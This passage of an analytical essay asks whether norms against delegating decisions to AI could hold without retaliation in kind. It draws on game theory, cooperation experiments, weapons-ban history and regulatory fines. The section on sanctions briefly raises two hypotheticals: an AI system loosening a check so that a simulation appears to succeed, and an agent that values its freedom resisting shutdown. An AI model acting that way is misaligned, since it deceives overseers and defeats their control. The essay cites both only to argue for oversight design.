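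Permanent matching also punishes mistakes. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one bank wrongly concludes that the other has delegated, then within 14 years it is more likely than not that a misunderstanding will have led both to delegate permanently. The banks could avoid this by matching for a limited time and then returning to human decisions. However, the first bank to delegate gains 2 in the year it delegates alone and loses only 0.5 in each year of matching. Its rival would have to keep matching for more than four years before the punishment outweighed the gain, whereas a nuclear exchange immediately outweighs the gain from first use.

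### A hundred firms

Matching works much less well as a punishment in a large group. Suppose each of 100 firms can gain 2 by delegating, and each firm that delegates does harm worth 10, shared equally among all 100. Every firm then loses 0.1 for each delegator. If all of them delegate, each firm gains 2 and loses 10, leaving it 8 worse off than if nobody had delegated.

A firm that delegates alone gains 1.9. It breaks even if 19 others copy it and loses only if at least 20 do. By then the other 79 firms, which kept to the norm, have lost 2.1 each. The 20 imitators have reduced the first delegator's payoff by 2 and the total payoff of all 100 firms by 160. A fine of 2 would have had the same effect on the delegator without hurting the firms that held back.

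Matching avoids the enforcement problem because each firm gains 1.9 by delegating, whatever the others do, so no firm has to sacrifice anything to punish. But onlookers cannot tell whether an imitator is punishing the first delegator or just making money, so a firm that wants to delegate anyway can claim that it is enforcing the norm.

If the other 99 firms were all certain to match a single breach for ever, a δ of about 0.19 would be enough to deter a firm from breaking the norm, because it would weigh an immediate gain of 1.9 against a permanent fall to −8. But if each firm has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the norm in a given year, perhaps because a new manager has never heard of it, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent, and the norm would probably collapse in its first year. The firms could agree to tolerate ten delegators and start matching at the eleventh, but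 then each firm would want to be one of the ten.

Competition economists study the same kind of threat because companies can use it to keep prices high. A company that undercuts the others gains customers until they cut their prices too. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, puts the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to such collusion. The threat of matching is likewise more plausible between two great powers, or among a handful of large AI companies, than among thousands of employers who use AI to decide whom to dismiss.

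### Withdrawing cooperation and punishing free riders

Economists have run laboratory experiments in which people can respond to a violator only by copying the violation. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute some to a common project. Each token contributed paid every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4.

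This game is a four-person prisoner's dilemma. Each student earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A student who kept everything while the others contributed in full earned 44, and a student who was the only one to contribute earned 8.

The students played ten rounds under these rules and another ten in which they could also punish one another. Some sessions began with the punishment rounds and others ended with them. In the punishment rounds, students saw what each group member had contributed and could assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 for three and 30 for ten. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while others had new, randomly chosen members every round.

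| Group membership | Punishment available | Average contribution, all rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New every round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Constant | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Constant | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 53 per cent of students in the constant groups contributed nothing when they could not punish each other, while 82.5 per cent contributed all 20 tokens when they could. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became available and dropped as soon as it ended, so the students evidently anticipated how others would respond.

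Fehr and Gächter explain the difference by what a cooperative student could do about a free rider. Without punishment, she could only contribute less herself. If she withheld 20 tokens, the free rider and the two members who had contributed each lost 8. Withholding also left her 12 tokens better off, so it looked like more free riding. With punishment points, she could hurt the free rider without hurting the other contributors. In constant groups, students who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average. When students in those groups received points for contributing less than all their tokens, they contributed more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

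These results are bad news for a norm that depends on matching, although the experiment differs from the repeated game between the banks. The students knew that each part would end after ten rounds. Standard theory predicts that selfish players would then contribute nothing from the start, with or without the option to punish. The students also couldn't build individual reputations, whereas banks know which competitor broke an agreement. Still, many students paid to punish people they were unlikely to meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. This willingness to punish suggests that the enforcement problem is smaller among people than theory predicts, but a company's board may be less willing than an angry student to spend money to punish a competitor.

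Copying can weaken a norm even if nobody openly breaks it. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, found that contributions fall over time because many people match others' contributions only partly. If everyone gave nine tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 12 tokens would fall below 5 by the tenth round. Human review of AI decisions could decline similarly if each firm reviewed slightly fewer cases than it believed its competitors did.

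Targeted punishment also has costs. In the first round with punishment, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned roughly 40 per cent less than without it, because they contributed too little and punished one another heavily. Groups whose members stayed the same were better off with punishment from the fourth round and ended about 20 per cent ahead. Groups with changing members took nine rounds to benefit and ended about 10 per cent ahead.

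A much larger experiment had less favourable results. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, recruited 7,100 participants and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk. In the first wave, allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what participants had. But it reduced a measure of the group's total earnings by 11 per cent on average, since punishing costs both sides money. A second wave found a smaller average reduction of 5.5 per cent, which was just short of statistical significance. Across the settings in that wave, the effect ranged from a 44 per cent loss to a 29 per cent gain.

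Whether participants could communicate best predicted how punishment turned out, and it also influenced whether longer games made punishment more effective. People who can talk may be able to agree on what counts as a breach before anyone punishes it. Participants in these games also contributed nearly three quarters of their money when they could not punish. Cooperation therefore does not always nearly collapse, as it did in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, when people can only withdraw it in response. However, some of the newer games allowed conversation or rewards, which the older ones did not.

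### Why delegation is hard to reverse

In the experiment, a student who had contributed nothing could contribute 20 tokens in the next round, but a firm that has stopped using human judgement may be unable to bring it back so quickly.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to individual users of AI. They can use it responsibly, checking its output when the task requires it, or accept most of its output to get more done. The payoffs have the same order as in the banking example, so each user does best by delegating while others check, but everyone is better off if all check than if none do.

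Users in this model change their habits depending on how much they trust the system, which errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. People who care mainly about the quantity of work tend to end up accepting the output, partly because mistakes are harder to notice in fluent text. Those who distrust the system at first tend to keep checking when the stakes are high. Delegation lock-in occurs when even careful users start to delegate because most others have done so and checking puts them at a disadvantage.

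Hila adapts an equation that the economist Brian Arthur used to explain how an inferior technology can stay dominant. With *Q* for the quality of the results, the value to one user of delegating when *n* people delegate is

*U*(*n*) = *Q*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *C* is the effort the user puts in and *r* is the benefit of working in the same way as each additional person. Quality may improve at first, but it falls once errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.05, and quality falls from 10 to 7 as the number of delegators rises from 50 to 100. The value of delegating still rises, from 7.5 to 8.5, because the benefit of doing what others do grows faster than the quality falls. Each user has a stronger reason to delegate although the work has got worse.

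The term *rn* matters for deterrence because it reduces what the first delegator loses when others imitate it. In the banking example, each bank earned 3 when both held back and 2.5 when both delegated. If automated banks can also settle deals with each other faster, and this adds 0.6 to what each earns, each gets 3.1 when both delegate. This is more than they earn when both hold back, so the threat of matching no longer deters either bank.

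Hila does not think lock-in is inevitable. A minority of careful users may persist, and lock-in can become unstable if errors accumulate and nobody can tell good work from bad. People can also establish norms by discussing what counts as acceptable use, and institutions can change the payoffs through audits, penalties and disclosure rules. The paper presents no data, and it concerns individuals, whereas a bank can pay for an audit department. It is useful here mainly because it shows why people might keep delegating after they have seen the results deteriorate.

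Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the loss of skill more closely. In their model, a person's skill grows with practice and declines when AI does the work, and the person delegates more whenever work done with AI appears to go better than work done alone. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine whether people keep their skill or end up performing worse than if they had never used AI, even though it helped them at first. More capable AI can make the second outcome more likely, because delegation looks beneficial for longer. If the share of delegated work is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. A rule that reserved a fixed share of decisions for people might protect their skill better than letting each firm respond to recent results, although this is an inference from a theoretical model.

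Lost skill makes a return to restraint costly even when everybody wants to return. Suppose the two banks have delegated for so long that their loan officers have left or forgotten how to judge an application. Each bank still earns 2.5 a year under mutual delegation. If both go back to human decisions, each earns 2 a year while it trains new staff and 3 a year after that. With a δ of 0.8, going back is worthwhile if training takes three years but not if it takes four. In the four-year case, the banks would not return to restraint after a breach, even though they were just patient enough to hold back in the first place. A bank that went back alone would do even worse.

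A bank without loan officers cannot easily stop matching a rival's delegation, which makes the threat of permanent matching more believable. If the banks understand this in advance, it may help deter the first breach. But it also rules out the milder strategy of matching for a few years and then forgiving, so a false alarm could end the norm for good.

### How large the private gain is

The payoffs above are invented, but some studies from 2026 indicate what firms gain from using AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but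 software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

If the private gain is as small as these figures suggest, matching deters delegation more easily. If a bank earned 3.2 instead of 5 by delegating alone, with the other payoffs unchanged, the required δ would fall from 0.8 to about 0.29.

But both studies measure the use of AI, not the transfer of decisions to it. A programmer who writes code with AI and then reviews it has delegated very little authority. Human review may be one reason so much extra code led to so few extra releases. If so, a firm that dropped the review could gain considerably more. It could also lose more through faulty software. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

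Firms also act on the gains they expect. More large companies were scaling up agents in 2026, even though the share reporting an effect on profit had not grown. They may expect profits later, or fear falling behind competitors who are doing the same. To deter such a firm, the threat of matching has to outweigh the gain it hopes for, which may be much larger than any it has measured.

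## What happened when no retaliation in kind was threatened

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that states held back from using gas and nuclear weapons because the enemy could reply with the same weapon. If fear of retaliation had been the only restraint, no state would have spared an enemy who couldn't reply in kind. The table sorts the best-known cases by whether the enemy could threaten retaliation in kind and by what the state with the weapon did.

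| | State held back | State used the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy could reply in kind | Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Gas on the Western Front, 1915–18 |
| Enemy could not, or hardly | American gas against Japan; gas in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan; American nuclear weapons in the crises of 1946–55 and against Iraq in 1991; British nuclear weapons in the Falklands | American atomic bombs on Japan, 1945; Italian gas in Ethiopia; Japanese gas in China; Iraqi gas against Iran |

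States have sometimes held back from using a weapon when nobody could reply in kind. Most of these cases come from Price and Tannenwald, who offer them as evidence that deterrence alone does not explain the restraint. Tannenwald adds the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain did not use its nuclear weapons against Argentina, which had none.

The table also offers some support for the pessimist's view. Since 1918, states that used gas on a large scale have done so against enemies who had little or none to use in return. Restraint may not require a threat of retaliation in kind, but gas attacks seem more likely without one.

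### Disputed cases

Some entries depend on what counts as a threat. When Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, its enemies had no comparable weapon ready, although Britain replied with chlorine five months later. North Korea had no known stock of gas, but its Soviet backers did. Iran was developing its own chemical weapons by the end of its war with Iraq. The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb, which is why Price and Tannenwald call it only a "virtual monopoly" over the first ten years.

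Whether other cases show restraint depends on what counts as use. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange, which some scholars count as a chemical weapon. French units in Algeria used irritant gas against fighters hiding in caves. The United States accused Soviet forces of using toxic agents in Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union denied. Without Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan, the list of cases is shorter, but it still includes the war against Japan, the Berlin crisis of 1948 and the wars of 1982 and 1991.

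### Why nobody used gas in Europe

Historians give three causes for the absence of gas warfare in Europe: fear of retaliation, abhorrence of gas and poor preparation. Price and Tannenwald argue that abhorrence partly explains the other two. Armies were unprepared because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. And fear of retaliation does not explain why governments dreaded gas more than incendiary bombs or submarine attacks on merchant ships, since the enemy could return those too.

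The bombing of cities shows that the ability to retaliate in kind may achieve little. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Germany and Britain both began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Both countries could also have retaliated with gas throughout the war, and neither used it on the other. Gas may have been less useful than bombs because soldiers and civilians had masks, but military staffs saw occasions when it would have been very useful, including the fighting at Dunkirk and the Normandy landings.

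Price and Tannenwald's reasoning is hard to test. If poor preparation and fear of retaliation both count as effects of the norm, almost any reason for holding back becomes evidence for the norm. They explicitly reject measuring each cause separately, because some of the causes may have mattered only once a norm existed. They may be right, but their approach leaves no way to tell how well the norm would have held if only one side had owned gas.

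### The United States and Japan

The war against Japan is closer to a clean test. Japanese troops were dug into tunnels and caves on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective, and Price and Tannenwald say the United States faced no threat of retaliation. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first.

The threat of retaliation in kind was perhaps not quite absent. Japan had gas and had used it in China. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American gas attacks in the Pacific might also have given Germany a reason to use gas in Europe. For about three months after that, the United States had almost no retaliation in kind to fear.

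During those months General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses this case and psychological research on how people trade off values they consider protected to argue that a taboo may no longer restrain a person when it conflicts with another norm. For Marshall, the other norm was protecting American soldiers' lives. Dolan argues that whether the state then breaks the taboo may depend on how widely other decision-makers and the public perceive the same conflict. The United States never used gas against Japan, but it dropped two atomic bombs in August and the war ended, so nobody knows whether the restraint would have survived an invasion.

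If Dolan is right, people could break a norm against delegating authority to AI out of moral obligation as well as for private gain. For example, a hospital director who believes that an AI system allocates intensive-care beds better than exhausted doctors do may feel obliged to let it decide, because lives are at stake. She might think this was right even if she had to pay a fine.

### Nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union could reply

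When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no other country had nuclear weapons, and there was no norm against using them. Price and Tannenwald describe the attacks as a continuation of the firebombing that had already destroyed much of urban Japan. American planners discussed dropping a third bomb later that month if Japan did not surrender.

Over the next ten years the United States faced crises in Berlin and Korea, at the besieged French base of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina, and over Quemoy and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups near the Chinese coast. It used no nuclear weapons in any of them, even though its leaders considered its conventional forces weak and its strategy relied more and more on the bomb.

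In the spring of 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any other weapons. The records suggest that public opposition worried them more than any material obstacle to using the bomb in Korea. During the second crisis over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, in 1958, State Department officials who thought Dulles too enthusiastic about nuclear weapons estimated how many civilians a nuclear strike there would kill, which seems to have dampened his interest. Price and Tannenwald don't claim that moral concern decided every crisis. They also mention a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effectiveness, disagreements over policy and chance.

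The contrast between 1945 and the 1950s suggests that a growing norm made some difference. But the United States was fighting a total war in 1945 and had less at stake in the later crises. Price and Tannenwald concede that the norm may never have been tested when vital American interests were at risk. They reply that American leaders once considered using nuclear weapons over fairly small interests, whereas people now widely assume that only the direst emergency could justify it. They also speculate that nuclear history might have looked different if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, who set the bomb apart by placing it under civilian control. The first leaders to have a technology may therefore influence which norms develop by how they treat it.

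By 1991 a senior American official could say of nuclear weapons, "We just don't do things like that." Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and a small nuclear weapon might have been effective against its troops in the desert. But the coalition gave up little by holding back, because its conventional weapons could do similar damage. They included fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon. Price and Tannenwald call this a permissive effect of the taboo, since the taboo allows other, equally destructive methods.

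A norm against delegating decisions to AI would also be easiest to keep where people can do nearly as well without delegating, for example by making decisions with AI advice. The norm might make practices it doesn't prohibit seem more acceptable. A firm that is not allowed to let an AI system dismiss people could adopt a fixed formula that dismisses the lowest-ranked tenth of its staff every year. It would comply with the norm without examining individual cases any better than the AI system would have.

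### Whom the ban on gas protected

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and said that the Ethiopians had not shown themselves worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas in 1988 by telling critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." Price and Tannenwald connect these remarks to the origins of the ban on gas. The ban had developed among European powers as part of what they thought distinguished civilised states, and it gave less protection to people outside that group. Some observers therefore thought the gas attacks in Ethiopia did not indicate how European powers would fight one another.

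A norm against delegation could become just as uneven. A bank might keep human reviewers for wealthy clients, who can complain or take their money elsewhere, but leave small loan applications to an AI system.

How violators defend themselves can also indicate how strong a norm is. Germany argued during the First World War that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. During the American debate on ratifying the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed likewise ridiculed the idea that bayonets and shrapnel were more humane than gas. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general ban and was defending its territory. Price and Tannenwald take this change as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. By that standard, a norm against delegating to AI is still weak if companies openly defend delegation.

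The table has only 16 entries, and besides the threat of retaliation, the cases differ in how useful the weapon was, how much the war mattered, what the public thought and whether the victims counted as equals. One clear case of restraint shows that a state can hold back without the threat, but the table is too small and mixed to show how much the threat adds to restraint. The selection is also uneven, because historians write about occasions when someone might have used the weapon and rarely about wars in which nobody considered it.

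### Reciprocity in 48 wars

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow uses a far larger set of cases and finds that reciprocity largely enforces the laws of war. Draft chapters he presented at the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), run by New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ), explain how he assembled the data.

The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, 48 wars by Lamberth and Scharre's count. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and recorded how each side treated the other on nine matters, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. He and his assistants graded the seriousness and the frequency of violations on four-point scales and combined the grades into four levels. There were 947 cases in which they had evidence to judge:

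| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 385 | 41% |
| High | 306 | 32% |
| Low | 195 | 21% |
| None | 61 | 6% |

Enemies tended to have similar levels of compliance. Both sides had the same level in 580 of 1,066 observations, which count every pair once from each side, and their levels differed by more than one step in only 76. When both states had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded to the other's violations between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly than when one or both had not, and full compliance was somewhat more likely. Morrow's explanation is that when both have ratified, each side knows what to expect from the other and what will bring a response.

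Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than those that had not, while ratification made little difference to other governments unless the enemy had ratified too. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst compliance record of all. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of that result, because no treaty covering it had entered into force and democracies carried out most of the major bombing campaigns.

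These findings support the pessimist more than Price and Tannenwald's cases do. Morrow looked for instances in which one side mostly followed the rules while the other committed frequent major violations. In most of them, the side that followed the rules had little ability to retaliate. North Korea, for example, could not respond in kind when United Nations forces bombed its cities. There were only seven instances in which a state decided to keep treating enemy wounded humanely although the enemy did not do the same.

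Morrow found that relative power had little effect on compliance, and no visible effect when both sides had ratified the treaty. If fear of retaliation were all that restrained states, strong ones should have broken the rules far more often against weak enemies. He suggests that leaders also face audience costs, meaning the support they lose when they break a public commitment. That penalty can come from a leader's own citizens, so it doesn't depend on what the enemy can do. A chief executive who publicly promised to keep people in charge of certain decisions could similarly face criticism from staff or customers for breaking that promise, but only if they found out.

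*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, reports that about 4 per cent of prisoners from Western powers died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57 per cent of Russian prisoners. The Soviet Union, unlike Germany and the Western powers, had not ratified the relevant treaties. But the Nazi leadership also despised the Soviet population on racial grounds, so the missing ratification can hardly explain the whole difference.

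Chilton also objects that if states comply mainly because others would retaliate, it is hard to explain treaties that provide public goods, such as a stable climate, or promote values, such as human rights. If one government mistreats its citizens, another cannot usefully punish it by mistreating its own. A norm protecting employees or borrowers from careless automated decisions is more like those treaties than like the laws of war, so Morrow's findings may be of little help in predicting whether it would hold.

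### Breaches that one person can commit

Chemical and biological weapons have the best record of the eight matters that Morrow compares in detail. He explains this by who is able to break each rule. The table lists the matters from the best record to the worst.

| Matter | Who can break the rule without orders |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Nobody, unless commanders hand out the weapons |
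| Ceasefires | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | Pilots |
| Cultural property | Any soldier |
| The wounded | Any soldier |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier |
| Civilians | Any soldier |

Compliance differs by about one whole level between chemical weapons and the treatment of civilians, roughly as much as it changes when an opponent goes from full compliance to none.

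When soldiers can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot tell whether their government has abandoned it. If an army finds that the other side has shot men who were surrendering, it may assume the killings were policy and retaliate, and the other side then retaliates too. Morrow found that armies respond at least as strongly to breaches by individuals as to official policy, and he suggests that this may push a government to discipline its soldiers. Still, the worst violations were usually policy. Compliance was low or absent in nearly three fifths of the cases in which a government had ordered the violations, but it remained high in about two thirds of the cases in which individuals were responsible.

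The record for chemical weapons probably overstates compliance, because the IILJ draft counts a state with no reported use as fully compliant. Morrow assumes that every state could have made such weapons, but some states in his data may have had no gas. That assumption doesn't affect the other matters, where compliance also falls as more people become able to break the rule.

The comparison with the rules protecting prisoners and civilians is discouraging for a norm against delegating authority to AI, because many people can break either unseen. A loan officer can paste an application into an AI system and adopt its answer without telling anyone. A competitor that discovers this cannot know whether the bank allows it. An officer who has to approve every loan can also sign without reading the files.

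Installing a system that settles thousands of applications, by contrast, requires somebody senior to approve the budget, sign a contract and have engineers connect the system to the bank's records. Like the use of gas, it depends on a decision near the top and leaves evidence. A norm is therefore more likely to restrain the automated systems a firm installs than the habits of individual employees. Even a norm that restrained only those systems would be useful, since one of them can settle more cases than hundreds of officers.

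### Chemical weapons since 1997

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, its members have had to rely on penalties other than retaliation in kind, and Syria tested those penalties most severely.

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American Legion notes that the use of gas provoked the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. President Obama threatened conventional air strikes, which helped persuade Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, adopted decisions on eliminating them. Inspectors then supervised the removal and destruction of Syria's declared stockpile.

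Chemical attacks in Syria continued after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. SNHR (2026), a report by the Syrian Network for Human Rights, puts the number of documented attacks at 222. OPCW investigators have so far attributed six to President Assad's forces, according to SNHR. All six took place between October 2016 and April 2018, at least three years after Syria joined the convention. One killed 43 people in the city of Douma. In another, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people whom the investigators could name. Chlorine has many civilian uses, so destroying the declared weapons could not remove the means to make more. The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a system that a firm bought to give advice can often make the decision instead.

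Working out who was responsible took years. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that Russia vetoed a joint United Nations and OPCW mission, after which OPCW members created their own investigation team. The team published its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), on Kafr Zeita, more than nine years after the attack there. The European Union condemned the attack a week after the report, in its diplomatic service's statement *Syria* (EEAS, 2026), but Assad had already lost power in December 2024. A ruler who discounts losses by 10% a year would give a penalty nine years away less than 40% of its full weight, and a ruler fighting for survival would probably give it much less.

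Some penalties came faster. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017, days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France a year later, after the attack on Douma. Investigators have attributed no later attacks to Assad's forces, although the United States reported another chlorine attack in 2019. Fear of further strikes may have restrained the Syrian government, but it also had less need of gas once the offensive that included the Douma attack had won back the outskirts of Damascus. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. The investigators gained better access only after Assad fell. OPCW (2026) records that a member of the investigation team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, when the organisation's head met the new president.

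In Ukraine the penalties have achieved less. In May 2024 the United States said that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and had also used riot-control gas as a weapon, which the convention forbids. Laboratories working for the OPCW found riot-control gas in samples from the Ukrainian front, though the organisation did not say who had used it. The United States, Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian military units and officials. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use was intensifying, so the sanctions had not stopped it. One reason may be that they added little to the restrictions Russia already faced over the invasion. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

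The ban has survived these breaches. Syria and Russia denied using gas and did not claim a right to it. Ukraine, a member of the convention, is not known to have replied in kind, so Russia's conduct has not set off an exchange like the one after Ypres. Not replying in kind helps preserve the taboo, on Doyle's view of reprisals, but it does little to protect soldiers from gas in the meantime.

### Which bans have lasted

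Lamberth and Scharre compare weapons bans from the crossbow onwards. They conclude that a ban's success depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value, and on whether restraint is practical. Practicality depends on how clear the rule is, how many states have to agree, whether they can control their own forces and whether they can check each other's compliance. The legal form of an agreement seems to matter little, which fits poorly with Morrow's finding that joint ratification strengthens compliance.

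Complete bans have generally done better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, states banned gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release it from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the rule. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew on board before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but surfacing exposed its submarines even to lightly armed merchant ships. By contrast, the ban on lasers designed to blind people has held so far. Because it applies to the weapon's purpose, the negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

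A norm against delegation resembles the rules that worked poorly. It lets an AI system advise but not decide, just as the submarine rules allowed an attack if the captain followed the procedure. It may also make those who comply slower than their competitors. A complete ban on delegating a single kind of decision, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, would be clearer and would need fewer parties to agree.

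Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. States have widely condemned chemical weapons but have not given up nuclear weapons, although nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Price and Tannenwald reject this kind of explanation, but the disagreement is partly about what counts as success. States have kept their nuclear weapons because they value them, but they have not used them since 1945. A norm against delegation would restrict how organisations use AI but not whether they own it, so the record of nuclear non-use is the closer comparison.

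Timing may matter as much as value. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, and Price and Tannenwald suggest this was perhaps the most important reason the stigma on gas succeeded. Luck also helped a good deal. Delegates accepted the declaration because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare lobbyists exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and military funding, and the fear they spread encouraged governments to ban it. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban against the advice of an expert committee. The Washington treaty never came into effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

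Lamberth and Scharre likewise think that a ban may be easier to reach before armed forces rely on a weapon. If they are right, people who want to restrict delegation should begin with decisions that AI systems do not yet make. Banks that have already replaced their loan officers will resist restrictions much harder than courts that still leave sentencing to judges.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the best test of a rule that did not depend on the threat of retaliation in kind. The 1997 treaty forbids its members to use mines whatever an enemy does, and allows no reservations. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but more than 160 states joined. Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success and think it probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

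In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations. The cluster munitions ban had also begun losing members earlier that year, when Lithuania left. The five governments wanted mines to defend their borders and did not expect Russia to remove its own in response. They were matching a rival, as a firm might delegate decisions to AI because it feared falling behind.

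Most members have remained in the landmine treaty, so the ban has lasted more than a quarter of a century without a threat of retaliation in kind. It failed first where members faced a dangerous neighbour that had never accepted it and where landmines were useful for defence. A norm against delegating authority to AI could fail in the same way, among firms or states whose strongest rival has never agreed to it. They might also leave it less openly, since a company can stop reviewing its AI system's decisions without telling anyone, while a state has to announce its withdrawal from the landmine treaty six months in advance.

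## Sanctions on firms that hand decisions to AI

A government that suffered a gas attack in 1915 had no higher authority to punish the attacker, so it had to retaliate itself or find allies who would help. A bank that lets an AI system decide on loans operates under a government that can fine it, withdraw its licence or let its customers sue, so its rivals don't have to punish it themselves. The comparison with weapons hides this difference, which removes much of the pessimist's argument in the case of firms, provided that the government can find out which firms have delegated decisions and can make the penalty large enough to deter them.

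### Why the penalty has to fall on the firm

If a broker cheats a client, the client can dismiss him, a court can fine or imprison him, and other clients may avoid him. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines whether the same sanctions would work on AI agents. These sanctions work on brokers because brokers want to keep their money, freedom and reputation. An AI agent doesn't by default value any of these, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter it.

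Kolt thinks it could backfire to train a system to care about its own money or survival so that punishment would affect its behaviour. An agent with its own money would have a conflict of interest with its client, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Many failures also come from a lack of competence, which threats would not fix. For example, a customer-service system might give wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation.

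DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes how delegation removes a personal deterrent. A scientist tempted to loosen a check so that a simulation appears to succeed knows that she may personally face consequences, and this affects her before she acts. If an AI system loosens the check, engineers may later retrain it or shut it down, and the laboratory may have to answer for the result, but none of this influenced the system's choice. The threat of a penalty therefore has to influence managers earlier, when they decide what the system may do and who checks it. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

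Fining the firm may not deter the manager who chose to delegate decisions to AI. She may earn a bonus for cutting costs and leave before the shareholders pay the fine. Rules that hold named executives responsible, like Britain's for senior bank managers, reduce this problem.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be what a firm gains by delegating unlawfully, *p* the chance that a regulator catches it, and *F* the penalty if it does. A firm that considers only its expected profit holds back if

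*pF* > *g*.

If the regulator catches one firm in ten and fines it 3 per cent of its annual turnover, the expected penalty is 0.3 per cent of turnover, which deters only gains smaller than that. A firm with a turnover of €1 billion would dismiss its reviewers to save €5 million, unless the regulator raised the chance of detection above one in six.

Even this overstates the fine's deterrent effect. If the fine comes four years after the gain, and the firm gives each year nine tenths of the weight of the year before, the threshold falls from 0.3 to about 0.2 per cent. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. But unlike matching by rivals, a fine works even if every firm would profit from delegating together.

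### Fines and bans

Governments and private bodies can penalize firms in several ways, which differ in who would notice a breach and how a firm could avoid the penalty.

| Sanction | Who would notice | Who pays | How a firm can avoid it |
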